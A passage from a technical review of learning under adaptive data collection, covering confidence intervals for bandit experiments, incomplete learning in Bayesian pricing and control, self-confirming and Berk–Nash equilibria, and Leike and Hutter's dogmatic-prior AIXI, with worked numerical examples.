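The evidence from other designs is mixed. In *Semi-parametric inference based on adaptively collected data*, Lin, Khamaru and Wainwright (2025) simulated 950 observations from a bandit with two treatments and 1,000 background variables, and the standard intervals covered the truth less often than they should have at every confidence level tried. *Adaptive Experimental Design Using Shrinkage Estimators* (2026) found no systematic shortfall, with the lowest coverage of the standard 95% interval between 94% and 96% under each of several allocation rules. Adaptive collection is therefore a poor guide by itself to whether error bars are wrong,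 and it is more useful to ask how much early luck could have changed the number of trials.

### Reweighting the results

Several corrections work on a finished data set if the learner kept the right records, and one of them uses the selection probabilities. *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments* (Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues, 2019) begins with an example of two identical arms. An experimenter splits the first half of the trials evenly, then gives 90% of the second half to whichever arm is ahead. As in the three-trial example, each arm's sample mean is too low on average.

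Horvitz–Thompson weighting removes this bias but makes the variance of an arm's estimate depend on whether the arm happened to have a 10% or a 90% selection probability in the second half. Results from that half add nine times as much variance at 10% as at 90%. Across runs, the estimates therefore form a mixture of a narrow curve and a wide one, which has heavier tails than a normal curve.

Hadad and colleagues add a second set of weights to even out the variance. A round with selection probability e and extra weight h contributes about h²/e to the variance, and the total has to be nearly the same in every run. Setting h to the square root of e achieves this, because h²/e is then always 1. In the example, h is 0.71 in the first half and either 0.95 or 0.32 in the second. The weighted estimate, divided by its standard error, is approximately normal in large samples even if the policy never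 converges.

The extra weights bring back a small bias, which vanishes as the sample grows. The method also needs a known, positive selection probability in every round, which rules out greedy and upper-confidence-bound policies because they choose without randomness. No weighting can make the error bars reliable for an arm that the learner stopped choosing after a few trials.

Zhang and colleagues avoid weights by analysing each batch separately. They take the difference between the two arms' averages within a batch, divide it by that batch's standard error, and combine the resulting scores equally. Earlier batches determine each batch's selection probability, so chance results within a batch can't affect its allocation. Each score is therefore close to standard normal whatever happened in earlier batches, even when the arms are tied.

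The drawback is that a lopsided batch adds as much noise to the total as a balanced one but contains less information about the gap between the arms. In the paper's simulations, the batch method controlled false positives better than Hadad and colleagues' weighted method in samples of up to about 300. From 500 observations, both were reliable, and the weighted method detected real differences slightly more often. The batch method had a clear advantage when payoffs drifted over time but the gap stayed constant, because such drift does not affect comparisons within a batch.

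### Intervals that hold at every moment

A more cautious approach is to build an interval that remains valid however many trials the learner takes. The 1/k bound on Bayes factors from the debate about stopping rules provides one. For each candidate mean, compute the Bayes factor against it, using as the alternative a normal distribution centred on that candidate with variance 1. Keep every candidate whose factor has stayed below 20. By the bound, the probability of ever discarding the true mean is at most 1/20. If the noise has variance 1, the candidates that pass after n trials lie within this distance of the average:

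√[ (n + 1)/n² × ln(400(n + 1)) ]

With probability at least 95%, an arm's true mean lies within this distance at every point on its hidden list, so the policy can't invalidate the interval by choosing where to stop reading. In 2021, Steven Howard, Aaditya Ramdas and colleagues developed a general theory of such intervals that does not assume normally distributed readings.

The drawback is that this interval is wider than the standard one. After 100 trials it is ±0.33 rather than ±0.20, and after 10,000 it is ±0.039 rather than ±0.020. The learner would need more than 40,000 trials to match the standard interval's width at 10,000. A related bound had very low power in Zhang and colleagues' simulations, meaning it rarely detected a real difference.

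Intervals may have to widen more when the learner estimates many effects together. According to *Avoiding the Price of Adaptivity* (2025), an interval meant to hold for any policy in a linear bandit must widen by a factor of order √(d log T), where d is the number of unknown effects and T the number of rounds. *Confidence Horizons* (2026) offers a compromise, with intervals meant to hold throughout a window chosen in advance. In one simulation with six arms and a window from round 500 to 1,500, coverage was close to 95% for every arm but slightly below it for some.

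### Rerunning the policy

Randomisation tests use the learner's own random choices. The simplest version tests the hypothesis that the choice of arm made no difference to any result. If that is true, the analyst can keep the results in the order they arrived and rerun the policy's random choices many times. The p-value is approximately the fraction of reruns in which the difference between the arms is at least as large as the observed one.

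This method works at any sample size and doesn't assume a normal distribution or a stable policy. But the analyst must know the policy well enough to rerun it, and the policy must include some randomness, or every rerun would make the same choices and there would be nothing to compare. Yash Nair and Lucas Janson developed tests for a wider range of hypotheses in 2023, though Du and colleagues note that the sampling these tests require can take too much computing to be practical.

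### Making the policy stable

If the experiment has not started, the learner can choose a policy for which standard intervals work. Yan and Zhong describe two changes to Thompson sampling that do this. One makes the random draws more spread out than the posterior, and the other adds a bonus to arms with few trials. With either change, exploration outweighs small chance differences between the arms' averages, so tied arms end up with nearly equal shares of the trials. The usual interval then has the right coverage in large samples, with no reweighting. Both changes make the learner try worse arms more often. In theory, the factor by which those trials increase can grow as slowly as one likes, although a very small change may take a very long run to have any effect.

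*Stabilizing Bandits using Regularization* (2026) applies the same idea to policies that set selection probabilities directly, but requires the average probabilities, rather than the counts, to be predictable. Han instead leaves ordinary Thompson sampling unchanged. The errors of tied arms then have a known distribution that is not normal but is easy to simulate, and an analyst can use it to set the width of the interval. The distribution's shape depends on how many arms are tied, which the analyst usually doesn't know.

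Stability is harder to get when the learner's model is wrong. Guo and Xu (2025), in *Statistical Inference for Misspecified Contextual Bandits*, study learners that see information about each case, such as a patient's age, before choosing an action. They show that LinUCB, a popular upper-confidence-bound rule that assumes payoffs follow a straight line, may never settle on a policy if the true relationship is curved. An interval based on normal errors can then fail to achieve its stated coverage.

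It is also unclear what quantity such an interval should cover, because when the true payoffs don't follow a line, the best-fitting line depends on where the learner uses the action. Suppose an action's true payoffs at settings 0, 1 and 2 are 0, 1 and 4. The best-fitting line has slope 1 if the learner uses the action only at the first two settings, 3 if only at the last two, and 2 if it uses all three equally. Guo and Xu define the target as the line that best fits the whole population, and estimate it by weighting each result by the inverse of its selection probability. For the estimate's errors to be normally distributed, they also need a policy whose selection probabilities converge, and they recommend rules that change their choices gradually as the estimates change. The drawback is that the learner cannot switch abruptly to whichever action looks best.

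### Learning the prior from many experiments

A company that runs many experiments can go back to Bayesian intervals and use the experiments to improve the prior, a method called empirical Bayes. Adusumilli and colleagues show that an analyst can use one standard version without knowing how each experiment's data were chosen. The analyst treats each experiment's average as if its sample size had been fixed in advance, then finds the prior that makes the full set of averages most probable.

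The method works because a learner's expected posterior equals its prior under any policy. If the analyst allows priors of any shape, the estimated prior is exactly the average of the posteriors it produces. A prior that puts all its probability on one value also has this property, so the property alone does not identify the right prior, but the paper proves separately that the data do.

Two other versions of empirical Bayes fail. One calculates the correction to each estimate from the distribution of observed averages, which adaptive sampling has distorted. The other treats an experiment's sample size as separate evidence about its effect. But the sample size depends on the results, so this method counts the same data twice and leaves extreme estimates too extreme.

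Adusumilli and colleagues applied the valid method to 61 of the ASOS experiments. The results suggest that very large and very small effects are more common than a normal prior would imply, though 61 experiments is a small sample for judging this.

The guarantee here applies to the average error of the estimates across experiments, so it does not give 95% coverage for any particular experiment. It also assumes the effects come from a common distribution. That is plausible for the arms of one experiment or the projects of one business unit, but the paper warns against pooling experiments on advertising with experiments on drugs.

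## Can a learner with a correct model stop learning before it finds the truth?

A learner can have the true hypothesis among its candidates, apply Bayes' rule without error, and still settle permanently on a belief that does not identify the truth. The large-sample results about error bars assume that the learner keeps trying every arm, but Bayes' rule determines only what the learner believes, not what it tries. Its beliefs may lead it to an uninformative action, one whose results have the same distribution under every hypothesis it still considers possible. Those results leave its beliefs unchanged, so it takes the same action again. Economists call this outcome incomplete learning.

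### A seller with two demand curves

Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010), in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, study a seller who quotes a price to each customer in turn, as a lender does with car loans. Each customer either buys or refuses. The seller knows that the chance of a sale at price p follows one of two lines:

- Steep curve: 1.4 − 0.9p
- Flat curve: 0.8 − 0.3p

The product costs nothing to supply, so the expected profit from a customer is the price times the chance of a sale. The best price is 0.78 if the steep curve is true and 1.33 if the flat curve is true. The curves cross at a price of 1, where the chance of a sale is 0.5 on both, so sales and refusals at that price don't help show which curve is true.

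Let q be the seller's probability that the flat curve is true. A greedy seller charges whatever maximises expected revenue from the next customer, which works out as

price = (1.4 − 0.6q) / (1.8 − 1.2q)

This price rises with q and equals 1 when q is 2/3. A seller with exactly that belief charges 1 and learns nothing from the result, so the seller charges 1 again.

This seller is certain that 1 is the wrong price. A price of 1 earns 0.500 per customer, while the right price would earn 0.544 under the steep curve or 0.533 under the flat one. The seller charges 1 because it is the best compromise when the true curve is unknown, but the seller never learns which curve is true by charging that price.

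### Why the belief cannot pass two thirds

Few sellers would start at exactly q = 2/3, but many drift towards it. A seller who starts at q = 0.5 charges about 0.92. The chance of a sale at that price is 0.575 under the steep curve and 0.525 under the flat one, so a sale lowers q to 0.477 and a refusal raises it to 0.528.

At any price below 1, a refusal is evidence for the flat curve. Could a run of refusals carry the belief past 2/3? Call the distance 2/3 − q the gap. Putting the greedy price into Bayes' rule shows that after a refusal

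new gap = old gap × (3 − q) / [(3 − 2q)(1 + q)]

The multiplier is positive for every q between 0 and 1, so a refusal can shrink the gap but cannot change its sign. A sale moves q the other way. A seller who starts below 2/3 therefore stays below it. Harrison and colleagues prove that a barrier of this kind exists for any two linear demand curves that produce such a trap, and that a seller who starts above it cannot cross it either.

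The barrier exists because the seller's experiments become less informative as the seller approaches it. The chances of a sale under the two curves differ by 0.6 × (1 − p), which shrinks to zero as the price p nears 1.

Close to the barrier, each customer is about equally likely to buy or refuse. Below it, a refusal closes about 16% of the remaining gap and a sale widens it by about 16%. One of each leaves the gap at 0.84 × 1.16 = 0.974 times its earlier size, so an even mixture of sales and refusals still pulls the belief towards 2/3. Loertscher and McLennan (2020) call this a "stochastic ratchet" in *Some People Never Learn, Rationally*. They show that it can trap a learner even when its belief can jump over the critical value, and that such traps can exist with any finite number of hypotheses. The belief can converge to the critical value if the logarithm of the distance between them falls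 on average with each observation. If the logarithm rises on average in every direction, the belief will not converge there.

### How often the seller gets stuck

Harrison and colleagues prove that the seller's belief eventually settles under any pricing policy. It cannot settle at a value where the price is still informative, because each new result would move it. It can therefore settle only at 0, 2/3 or 1, and a seller who starts at 0.5 cannot reach 1 without passing 2/3.

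The expected future belief always equals the current one, as shown earlier for any policy. If s is the probability of getting stuck at 2/3, then

0.5 = s × 2/3 + (1 − s) × 0

so s = 0.75. This splits unevenly between the two curves. If the flat curve is true, the seller's belief in it cannot fall to 0, because a calibrated learner is never certain of something false. The seller then gets stuck in every run. For the overall figure to be 75%, it must also get stuck in half the runs where the steep curve is true. The same calculation for other starting beliefs gives:

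| Starting belief in the flat curve | Stuck if the steep curve is true | Stuck if the flat curve is true | Stuck overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 12.5% | 100% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 100% | 75% |
| 0.8 | 100% | 50% | 60% |

The stuck seller's belief is calibrated. Of every four runs that start at 0.5, on average two have the flat curve and get stuck, one has the steep curve and gets stuck, and one has the steep curve and the seller discovers it. The flat curve is therefore true in two thirds of the stuck runs, which is the probability the stuck seller gives it. But calibration doesn't guarantee that the seller will ever learn which curve is true.

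The losses also keep accumulating. In 10,000 simulated runs that started at 0.5, the average loss after 500 customers equalled the ideal revenue from about 27 of them and was still growing in proportion to the number of customers.

Harrison and colleagues also give an example in which a greedy seller does find the truth. The demand curves are S-shaped and cross at a price of 0.95. At intermediate beliefs, expected revenue peaks at both a low price and a high price. When the seller's belief in the high-price curve passes 0.54, the greedy price jumps from 0.87 to 3.12, skipping the prices around 0.95. Every price the seller charges is therefore informative, and the probability the seller assigns to the wrong curve shrinks exponentially. In the example with straight-line demand, a small change to the pricing rule that keeps prices away from 1 has the same effect.

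### Learners that plan ahead

A seller who allowed for the value of information would sometimes charge a price other than the greedy one in order to learn. In 1974 Michael Rothschild showed that even such a seller, acting optimally over an endless future, might never find the truth. Rothschild's seller chooses from a finite list of prices and discounts the future, so a payoff one round later counts for δ times as much as a payoff now, with δ less than 1. A seller following the optimal policy can settle on an inferior price permanently.

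A bandit problem with two arms shows why. The familiar arm succeeds with probability 0.5. The new arm is equally likely to be good or poor, and as in the earlier examples, it succeeds with probability 0.8 if good and 0.2 if poor. Playing the familiar arm is an uninformative action because it gives no information about the new arm. Once an optimal learner has switched to the familiar arm, no later result can give it a reason to switch back.

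Each success on the new arm multiplies the odds that it is good by four, and each failure divides them by four. The learner's belief therefore depends only on how many more failures than successes it has seen. If the arm is good, the probability that failures will ever be ahead by m is (0.2/0.8)^m, or one in 4^m. The optimal learner gives up at these points:

| Discount factor | Gives up when failures lead by | Belief that the arm is good | Chance of abandoning a good arm |
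|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 1 in 4 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 0.06 | 1 in 16 |
| 0.99 | 3 | 0.015 | 1 in 64 |
| 0.999 | 5 | 0.001 | 1 in 1,024 |

A more patient learner makes this mistake less often, but no discount factor below 1 reduces the chance to zero. Discovering that the arm is good would add 0.3 per round, or at most 0.3/(1 − δ) in total after discounting. Once the arm is sufficiently unlikely to be good, the expected future gain from another trial is smaller than the expected immediate loss. Brezzi and Lai (2000), in *Incomplete Learning from Endogenous Data in Dynamic Allocation*, also traced incomplete learning in a general class of bandit problems to discounting.

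Rothschild's result left open whether a seller free to charge any price would do better, since it could run experiments as small and cheap as it liked. In 1984 Andrew McLennan showed that this freedom isn't always enough. With two suitably chosen linear demand curves, a seller who puts a small positive weight on future profits still gets stuck at the crossing price with positive probability. Loertscher and McLennan explain that when the discount factor δ is small, the optimal price stays close to the greedy one, so the seller can still get stuck. When δ is close to 1, an almost uninformative price is generally a bad choice, and the optimal price jumps from one side of the crossing to the other, much as the greedy price does with the S-shaped curves.

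Easley and Kiefer (1988), in *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters*, confirmed that both outcomes are possible in a much wider class of problems. Beliefs converge under general conditions, but the learner does not always become certain of the truth. Complete learning is optimal in some cases and not in others.

A learner can choose the best action without ever identifying the truth. In the bandit example, a learner with δ = 0.9 who gives up on the new arm is right to do so in 16 runs out of 17, although it never becomes certain. In 1991 Philippe Aghion, Patrick Bolton and colleagues therefore asked the narrower question of whether an optimal experimenter eventually learns enough to obtain the highest possible payoff. They found that this depends heavily on local features of the payoff function, such as its smoothness. If payoffs contain no noise and vary smoothly with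 the action, a tiny change of action affects the payoff very little and reveals the slope exactly. Noise makes the change in payoff hard to detect, so measuring it takes many trials.

A learner may also gain very little by stopping early. Easley and Kiefer (1989), in *Optimal Learning with Endogenous Data*, proved that for any margin, however small, some policy comes within that margin of the optimal payoff and still learns every parameter that the data could identify. In the bandit example with δ = 0.9, suppose the learner has given up on the new arm but tries it again every fiftieth round. Each test lowers the expected payoff in its round by at most 0.3, and discounting reduces the first test's loss to 0.5% of that amount. All the future tests together lower the total discounted payoff by at most about 0.0016, compared with a total of 5 from playing the familiar arm forever. If the tests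 never stop, the learner is certain to find out which kind of arm the new one is.

This makes it look as if complete learning sacrifices little, but only because the learner hardly cares about the distant rounds in which it would discover the truth. Discounting shrinks both the loss from the tests and the benefit of their results to almost nothing. The two policies are very different for someone who will inherit the learner's beliefs, such as its successor in the job.

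### How common are uninformative actions?

The seller's trap requires a price at which the two hypotheses predict the same results. With two hypotheses and two possible outcomes, the price has to satisfy one equation, and such a price often exists. If customers could buy none, one or two units, the price would have to satisfy two equations at once, which would happen only by coincidence. Loertscher and McLennan count equations in this way and conclude that such traps are to be expected only when each observation is a yes or no.

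They add an exception that may matter more in practice. Suppose a law has fixed a price for many years and then lapses. The seller will have ruled out every hypothesis that predicts the wrong sales at the legal price. The remaining hypotheses all predict the same sales at that price, however many kinds of outcome there are, so the seller learns almost nothing more by charging it. Any long-standing habit can have this effect, because experience with it eliminates only the hypotheses that wrongly predict its results.

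### Learning from a system under control

Engineers met the same problem in adaptive control, where a controller estimates how a system responds while steering it. *Adaptive control of Markov chains, I* (Borkar and Varaiya, 1979) analysed a controller with a finite set of candidate models, one of them true. At each step, the controller picks the candidate that makes the data most probable and applies the control rule designed for it. Borkar and Varaiya proved that the estimate converges, but not necessarily to the true model. The limit is only guaranteed to predict the same behaviour as the true model under the control rule designed for that limit.

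Engineers call a system and its controller together a closed loop, and learning about the system from such data closed-loop identification. As an example, suppose a heater's temperature error in the next minute equals A times the current error, plus B times the correction the controller applies, plus random noise with variance 1. The cost to be minimised is the long-run average of the squared error plus the squared correction. The controller considers two models:

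| Model | A | B | Best correction | Average cost if the model is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.69 | 0.5 | −0.38 × error | 1.53 |
| False | 1 | 1 | −0.62 × error | 1.62 |

A controller that believes the false model applies a correction of −0.62 times the error. The false model predicts that, on average, 1 − 0.62 = 0.38 of each error will remain a minute later. Under the true model the figure is 0.69 − 0.5 × 0.62, which is also 0.38. The two models therefore assign the same probability to everything the controller will observe. If it starts with 0.6 probability on the false model and always acts on the more probable model, that probability will still be 0.6 after a million readings. Its average cost will be 1.62, as the false model predicts. A gentler correction would reduce it to 1.53.

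Campi and Kumar (1998), in *Adaptive Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control*, point out that errors of this kind tend to make the model overestimate the lowest cost the system can achieve. When the estimate has settled, the controller's actual cost equals the cost that its model predicts. Since the true system is achieving that cost, its lowest achievable cost cannot be higher. An overestimate can therefore persist, whereas the controller detects an underestimate when it acts on the model and incurs a higher cost than predicted. In a bandit problem, the same asymmetry makes a greedy learner's reward averages too low. Campi and Kumar's remedy uses this asymmetry by slightly favouring models with low predicted costs.

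The greedy seller and this controller both track their uncertainty. A common shortcut, called certainty equivalence, is to compute a single best estimate and act as if it were exactly right. *On Incomplete Learning and Certainty-Equivalence Control* (Keskin and Zeevi, 2017) studies the effects of this shortcut in a simple model where each response is an unknown number θ times the learner's setting x, plus noise. The learner estimates θ by least squares and then sets x to the estimate minus 1. If the estimate ever reaches 1, x becomes 0, the response is pure noise, and the estimate never changes again.

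In 2,000 simulated runs with a true θ of 2.5 and noise with a standard deviation of 3, the estimate settled at 1 about 20% of the time, and it stayed there when those runs were extended from 10,000 rounds to 30,000. Keskin and Zeevi prove that this happens with positive probability whatever the true value is. As the estimate approaches 1, the learner's settings shrink towards 0, so the responses carry less information and the estimate is less likely to move away.

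The sum of the squared settings measures how much information the learner has gathered. The estimate converges to the truth in runs where that sum grows without limit, and to 1 in runs where it stays finite. With a flat prior, the least-squares estimate is also the posterior mean, and the posterior standard deviation is 3 divided by the square root of the same sum, so in a stuck run the posterior never narrows to a point. The learner could tell from the posterior standard deviation that it had not finished learning, but under certainty equivalence it chooses each action from the estimate alone.

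### Self-confirming equilibrium

Players in a game can also hold false beliefs because their own choices keep them from seeing evidence against those beliefs. In *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, Levine and Fudenberg (1993) define an equilibrium in which each player's strategy is a best response to that player's beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens when the game is played this way. The beliefs can still be wrong about what would happen in situations that never arise.

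For example, suppose a firm decides each year whether to enter a rival's market. Staying out earns it 1. Entering earns 2 if the rival tolerates it and 0 if the rival starts a price war. The firm believes a price war is 70% likely, so it expects only 0.6 from entering and stays out. The rival would actually tolerate entry every time. The firm's predictions about what it observes are all correct, because it never enters and so never observes how the rival would respond. These strategies are not a Nash equilibrium, the standard solution concept in game theory, because that requires each player's strategy to be a best response to what the others would actually do.

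The controller with the false heater model meets the same two requirements, with nature in place of the rival. It does what is best given its belief, and its belief correctly predicts the results of what it does. The seller stuck at 2/3 meets them too, since he correctly expects half of all customers to buy at a price of 1. The economic and engineering results also show how a learner gets into this position. It may begin with an open mind and collect informative data for a while, until its own choices stop producing such data.

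### A prior that makes testing look fatal

The seller and the bandit learner stop while still unsure, but *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) constructs a Bayesian agent that may never begin to explore. The agent is a version of AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter proposed in 2000, which takes the actions with the highest expected discounted reward. Its prior gives positive probability to every environment that a computer program could generate, so it includes the true environment if a program could generate that one.

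The construction starts with any habit a program could carry out, such as always playing arm 1. It adds a hypothesis under which the world behaves normally while the agent keeps to the habit, but gives a reward of 0 forever once the agent departs from it. Leike and Hutter call this outcome hell and the resulting prior dogmatic. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the construction's adjustable threshold is set to, say, 0.1, the hell hypothesis has a probability of 1/1.1, about 0.91, and the hypotheses in the ordinary universal prior share the remaining 0.09.

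While the agent follows its habit, both parts of the prior predict the same observations, so the probability of hell stays at 0.91 however much data arrives. Departing from the habit has an expected reward of at most 0.09 × 1 + 0.91 × 0 = 0.09 per round, so the agent keeps to the habit as long as it expects more than 0.1 per round from it. In a bandit problem, a prior of this kind with a low enough threshold can keep the agent on any arm that gives a reward above zero. In a task that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit, it can keep the agent predicting only one bit in three correctly, when tossing a coin would get half of them right.

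Patience doesn't help this agent learn. In the bandit example, a test leads to at most one poor round, so the more a learner values the future, the more tests it is willing to make. Under the hell hypothesis, a test would ruin every later round, so a patient agent has as much reason to avoid it as an impatient one.

The agent's forecasts of the rewards from its own policy still converge to the true values, as the firm's do when it stays out of the market. But the agent cannot correct its belief about the actions it avoids.

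### Is the prior at fault, or the ideal?

One response is that nobody should hold such a prior, because it links catastrophe to abandoning one arbitrary habit, with no evidence. Leike and Hutter themselves say that such priors should count as unnatural, but it is hard to say what a natural one would be. AIXI's prior gives more weight to environments with short programs, and which programs are short depends on the programming language, or more exactly on the universal machine chosen to run them.

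One could require a language that translates easily to and from some standard language, though somebody would still have to choose the standard. This would exclude dogmas about very complicated habits, but not about simple ones. With a threshold of 0.1, any program written in the original language needs only four extra bits to run in the dogmatic language. Translating the other way requires a description of the habit, which is short if the habit is "always play arm 1".

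For pure prediction, the choice of language hardly matters. An agent that only forecasts a sequence generated by some program will make a limited number of mistakes, and changing the language alters that limit only by a constant. The agent receives the same data whatever it believes, so the data eventually outweigh a bad prior. Leike and Hutter prove that no similar guarantee exists for an agent that acts. For any policy that a program could carry out, there is a universal prior under which the optimal agent, in every environment, earns almost exactly what it would earn by following that policy. We can therefore infer almost nothing about how well an agent will do from the fact that it is Bayes-optimal under some universal prior.

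The dogmatic agent is still Bayes-optimal, because it achieves the highest expected reward given its beliefs. Bayes-optimality doesn't guarantee success in every environment. About 91% of worlds drawn at random from the agent's prior would punish the first departure forever, and the cautious agent would do better on average than a curious one. Similarly, someone who is 91% sure that a mushroom is deadly reasonably refuses to taste it to find out. An observer who finds AIXI's caution absurd is judging it by a different prior.

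A designer could instead require the agent to explore more than its beliefs recommend. Leike and Hutter discuss BayesExp, a policy by Tor Lattimore that adds bursts of exploration to a Bayesian agent. With any universal prior, the agent's average shortfall from the best achievable reward shrinks to zero over time. But it meets this standard by taking actions it believes are very likely to be dangerous or to lose a great deal of reward. The standard is also weaker than it sounds, because it compares the agent only with the best it can do from its current position. An agent trapped in a pit meets it, since none of its actions there affect its reward.

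The guarantee is more valuable where no mistake is permanent. If the learner can always get from any situation to any other, observes which situation it is in, and looks further and further ahead as time passes, then the Bayes-optimal policy approaches the best possible performance. A learner that knows it can always recover gives no probability to an irreversible disaster, so it cannot have a superstition about hell.

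In the dogmatic case, the prior is mostly at fault, since the same decision rule would test the habit if the prior gave less weight to the danger of breaking it. But optimal planning is also partly at fault. Laurent Orseau had already shown that AIXI fails to approach the best achievable reward in some computable environments. Leike and Hutter attribute this to the fact that any agent that discounts the future must start exploiting what it knows before it has explored enough. The seller's failure came from the greedy policy, since the prior gave even odds to two curves, one of which was true. Neither an open-minded prior nor optimal planning ensures that a learner's final beliefs are true, rather than merely reasonable given where it started, so anyone who wants true beliefs has to require them separately.

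## What does the learner come to believe when none of its hypotheses is true?

A learner whose hypotheses are all false usually comes to believe the one that best predicts the results of its own actions. But its beliefs also determine those actions, so it can become certain of different false hypotheses in different runs, and in some problems it never settles on one. Unlike the stuck learners of the previous section, which had the truth among their hypotheses, a learner with a misspecified model gives the truth zero probability from the start, and no amount of data can raise it.

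### The best of a bad set

Robert Berk worked out the case of an independent sample in 1966. Jin (2026), in *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives*, summarises the theorem: the learner's belief concentrates on the hypotheses that fit best, though the theorem does not select among several that fit equally well. The measure of fit is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for a hypothesis H is

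D(H) = Σ P*(y) × ln [P*(y) / P(y | H)]

where P* is the true process and the sum runs over all possible results y. D(H) is zero if H gives every result its true probability, and it grows as H's predictions get worse.

Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and the learner considers only two possibilities, 50% and 80%. Their divergences are 0.020 and 0.105. On average, each toss raises the log odds in favour of 50% by the difference, 0.085. After 60 heads in 100 tosses, a learner that started with even odds gives odds of about 4,700 to 1 that the coin is fair, although it is not.

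### An action that supports itself

When the learner chooses what data to collect, the best-fitting hypotheses depend on its action. Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo based an equilibrium concept on this fact in 2016. Let D(a, H) be the divergence of H on the results of action a, and let best(a) be the set of hypotheses that minimize D(a, H). Action a is a Berk–Nash equilibrium if it has the highest expected payoff under some belief that gives all its probability to best(a). The learner then does what is best given its beliefs, and those beliefs fit the results of that action as well as the model allows.

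Economists often illustrate the idea with a seller who is wrong about how strongly customers react to price. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (Dai, Chen and Qian, 2026) uses a version of this problem. Suppose, for example, that average sales at price p are really 12.5 − 1.5p, but the seller is sure they are w − p and tries to learn w from sales. The product costs nothing to supply, so if the seller were right, the best price would be w/2.

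At a price of 6, the seller sells 3.5 units on average, concludes that w is 9.5, and cuts the price to 4.75. Sales rise to about 5.4, the estimate of w rises to about 10.1, and the price goes up to 5.06. These adjustments shrink until the price reaches 5. At that price the seller sells 5 units on average, as w = 10 predicts, and 5 is the best price if w is 10. A seller who pooled all past sales would reach the same price more slowly. The best price is actually about 4.17, which would bring in 26.04 per period instead of 25, but the seller can't learn this from sales at a price of 5.

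This seller's predictions are right for the price actually charged, as self-confirming equilibrium requires. Berk–Nash equilibrium allows predictions to be wrong even about the results the learner sees, as long as no other hypothesis in the model fits those results better.

### Two arms and two false hypotheses

Dai and colleagues worked out what happens in the smallest problem of this kind. A learner uses Thompson sampling on two arms and considers two hypotheses, A and B. A implies that arm 1 is better, and B that arm 2 is better. (If both favoured the same arm, the learner would always play it, and Berk's theorem would apply directly.)

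The outcome depends on which hypothesis each arm's results support. Suppose payoffs have normal noise with variance 1. The average change in the log odds of A against B from one trial of an arm, called the drift, is

(A's prediction − B's prediction) × (true mean − midpoint of the two predictions)

A positive drift means that the arm's results support A. There are three regimes:

| Regime | Arm 1, which A favours, supports | Arm 2, which B favours, supports | Long-run belief |
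|---|---|---|---|
| Self-confirming | A | B | Certain of A in some runs, of B in others |
| One hypothesis dominant | A | A | Certain of A |
| Self-defeating | B | A | Never settles |

In one example of the self-confirming regime, A predicts average payoffs of 1 for arm 1 and 0 for arm 2, while B predicts 0 and 0.8. The true averages are 0.9 and 0.7. The drift is 1 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.40 on arm 1 and −0.8 × (0.7 − 0.4) = −0.24 on arm 2. Playing arm 1 therefore strengthens the learner's belief in A, which makes it play arm 1 more often. The same happens with arm 2 and B.

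The two forces balance when the learner gives A a probability of 0.24/0.64 = 0.375. Above that value, belief in A tends to grow, and below it to shrink. Early luck can still carry the belief across this point. A rough calculation shows that a learner starting at even odds ends on arm 1 in about 60% of runs. In the other 40% it plays arm 2 for good and loses 0.2 per trial. (An appendix to the paper gives the balance point, 0.375, as the probability of ending on arm 1, but the paper's main proof shows that this probability depends on the starting belief.)

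A learner stuck on arm 2 has strong evidence that B is false. B predicts an average of 0.8, but the arm averages 0.7, and after 10,000 trials that gap is ten standard errors wide. But Bayes' rule only compares hypotheses with each other, and A fits this arm's data far worse because it predicts an average of 0. To discover that B is false, the learner would have to test B directly against the data, outside its Bayesian updating.

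In the self-defeating regime, each hypothesis predicts too high an average for the arm it leads the learner to play. Suppose A predicts averages of 1 on arm 1 and 0 on arm 2, B predicts 0 and 1, and the true averages are 0.3 and 0.2. The drift is 1 × (0.3 − 0.5) = −0.20 on arm 1 and −1 × (0.2 − 0.5) = 0.30 on arm 2. When the learner trusts A, it plays arm 1, gets much less than 1 on average, and moves towards B. It then plays arm 2, again gets much less than 1, and moves back towards A.

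Since the belief keeps returning to the middle, the average drift over a long run has to be zero. If the learner plays arm 1 in a fraction f of rounds, then

f × (−0.20) + (1 − f) × 0.30 = 0

so f is 0.6. The learner earns 0.26 per round on average, while arm 1 alone would bring 0.30. The belief also swings widely. By a rough calculation, the learner is more than 90% sure of one hypothesis or the other in about four rounds out of ten. Someone who looked at it in one of those rounds could easily conclude that it had finished learning.

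Esponda and Pouzo's definition of a Berk–Nash equilibrium covers mixtures of actions as well as single actions, and in this regime a mixture of 60% arm 1 and 40% arm 2 qualifies. Under that mixture, A and B fit the data equally well, and a learner who gives each a probability of one half is indifferent between the arms. The equilibrium therefore predicts how often the learner plays each arm, but not how much its beliefs fluctuate. Dai and colleagues place this regime outside the Berk–Nash framework because neither the action nor the belief ever settles, which is correct only if the framework is restricted to single actions.

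A dominant hypothesis avoids long-run loss only if it also picks the better arm. The paper's summary of the two-arm case lists no long-run loss for a dominant hypothesis, although its formula for larger problems does allow for one. Suppose A predicts average rewards of 1 for arm 1 and 0 for arm 2, B predicts 0 and 3, and the true averages are 0.6 and 1.4. Results from both arms support A, because 0.6 is closer to 1 than to 0, and 1.4 is slightly closer to 0 than to 3. The learner becomes certain of A and plays arm 1 forever, getting less than half the average reward of arm 2.

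With more hypotheses, the same three patterns can combine. For instance, the learner may discard several hypotheses and keep switching between the remaining two. It can switch among all of them forever only if their drifts can cancel out. Dai and colleagues show that if the drifts are random and equally likely to point either way, the chance that they can cancel is 2^(1−m) for m hypotheses. That is one in two for two hypotheses but one in 512 for ten, so a learner with many hypotheses will usually discard most of them.

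### The seller who never settles on a price

In 1991, Yaw Nyarko described a monopolist who had a wrong model of demand and switched endlessly between actions. Jin explains that this happened because, whichever action the monopolist took, the hypotheses that best fit the results made a different action look best.

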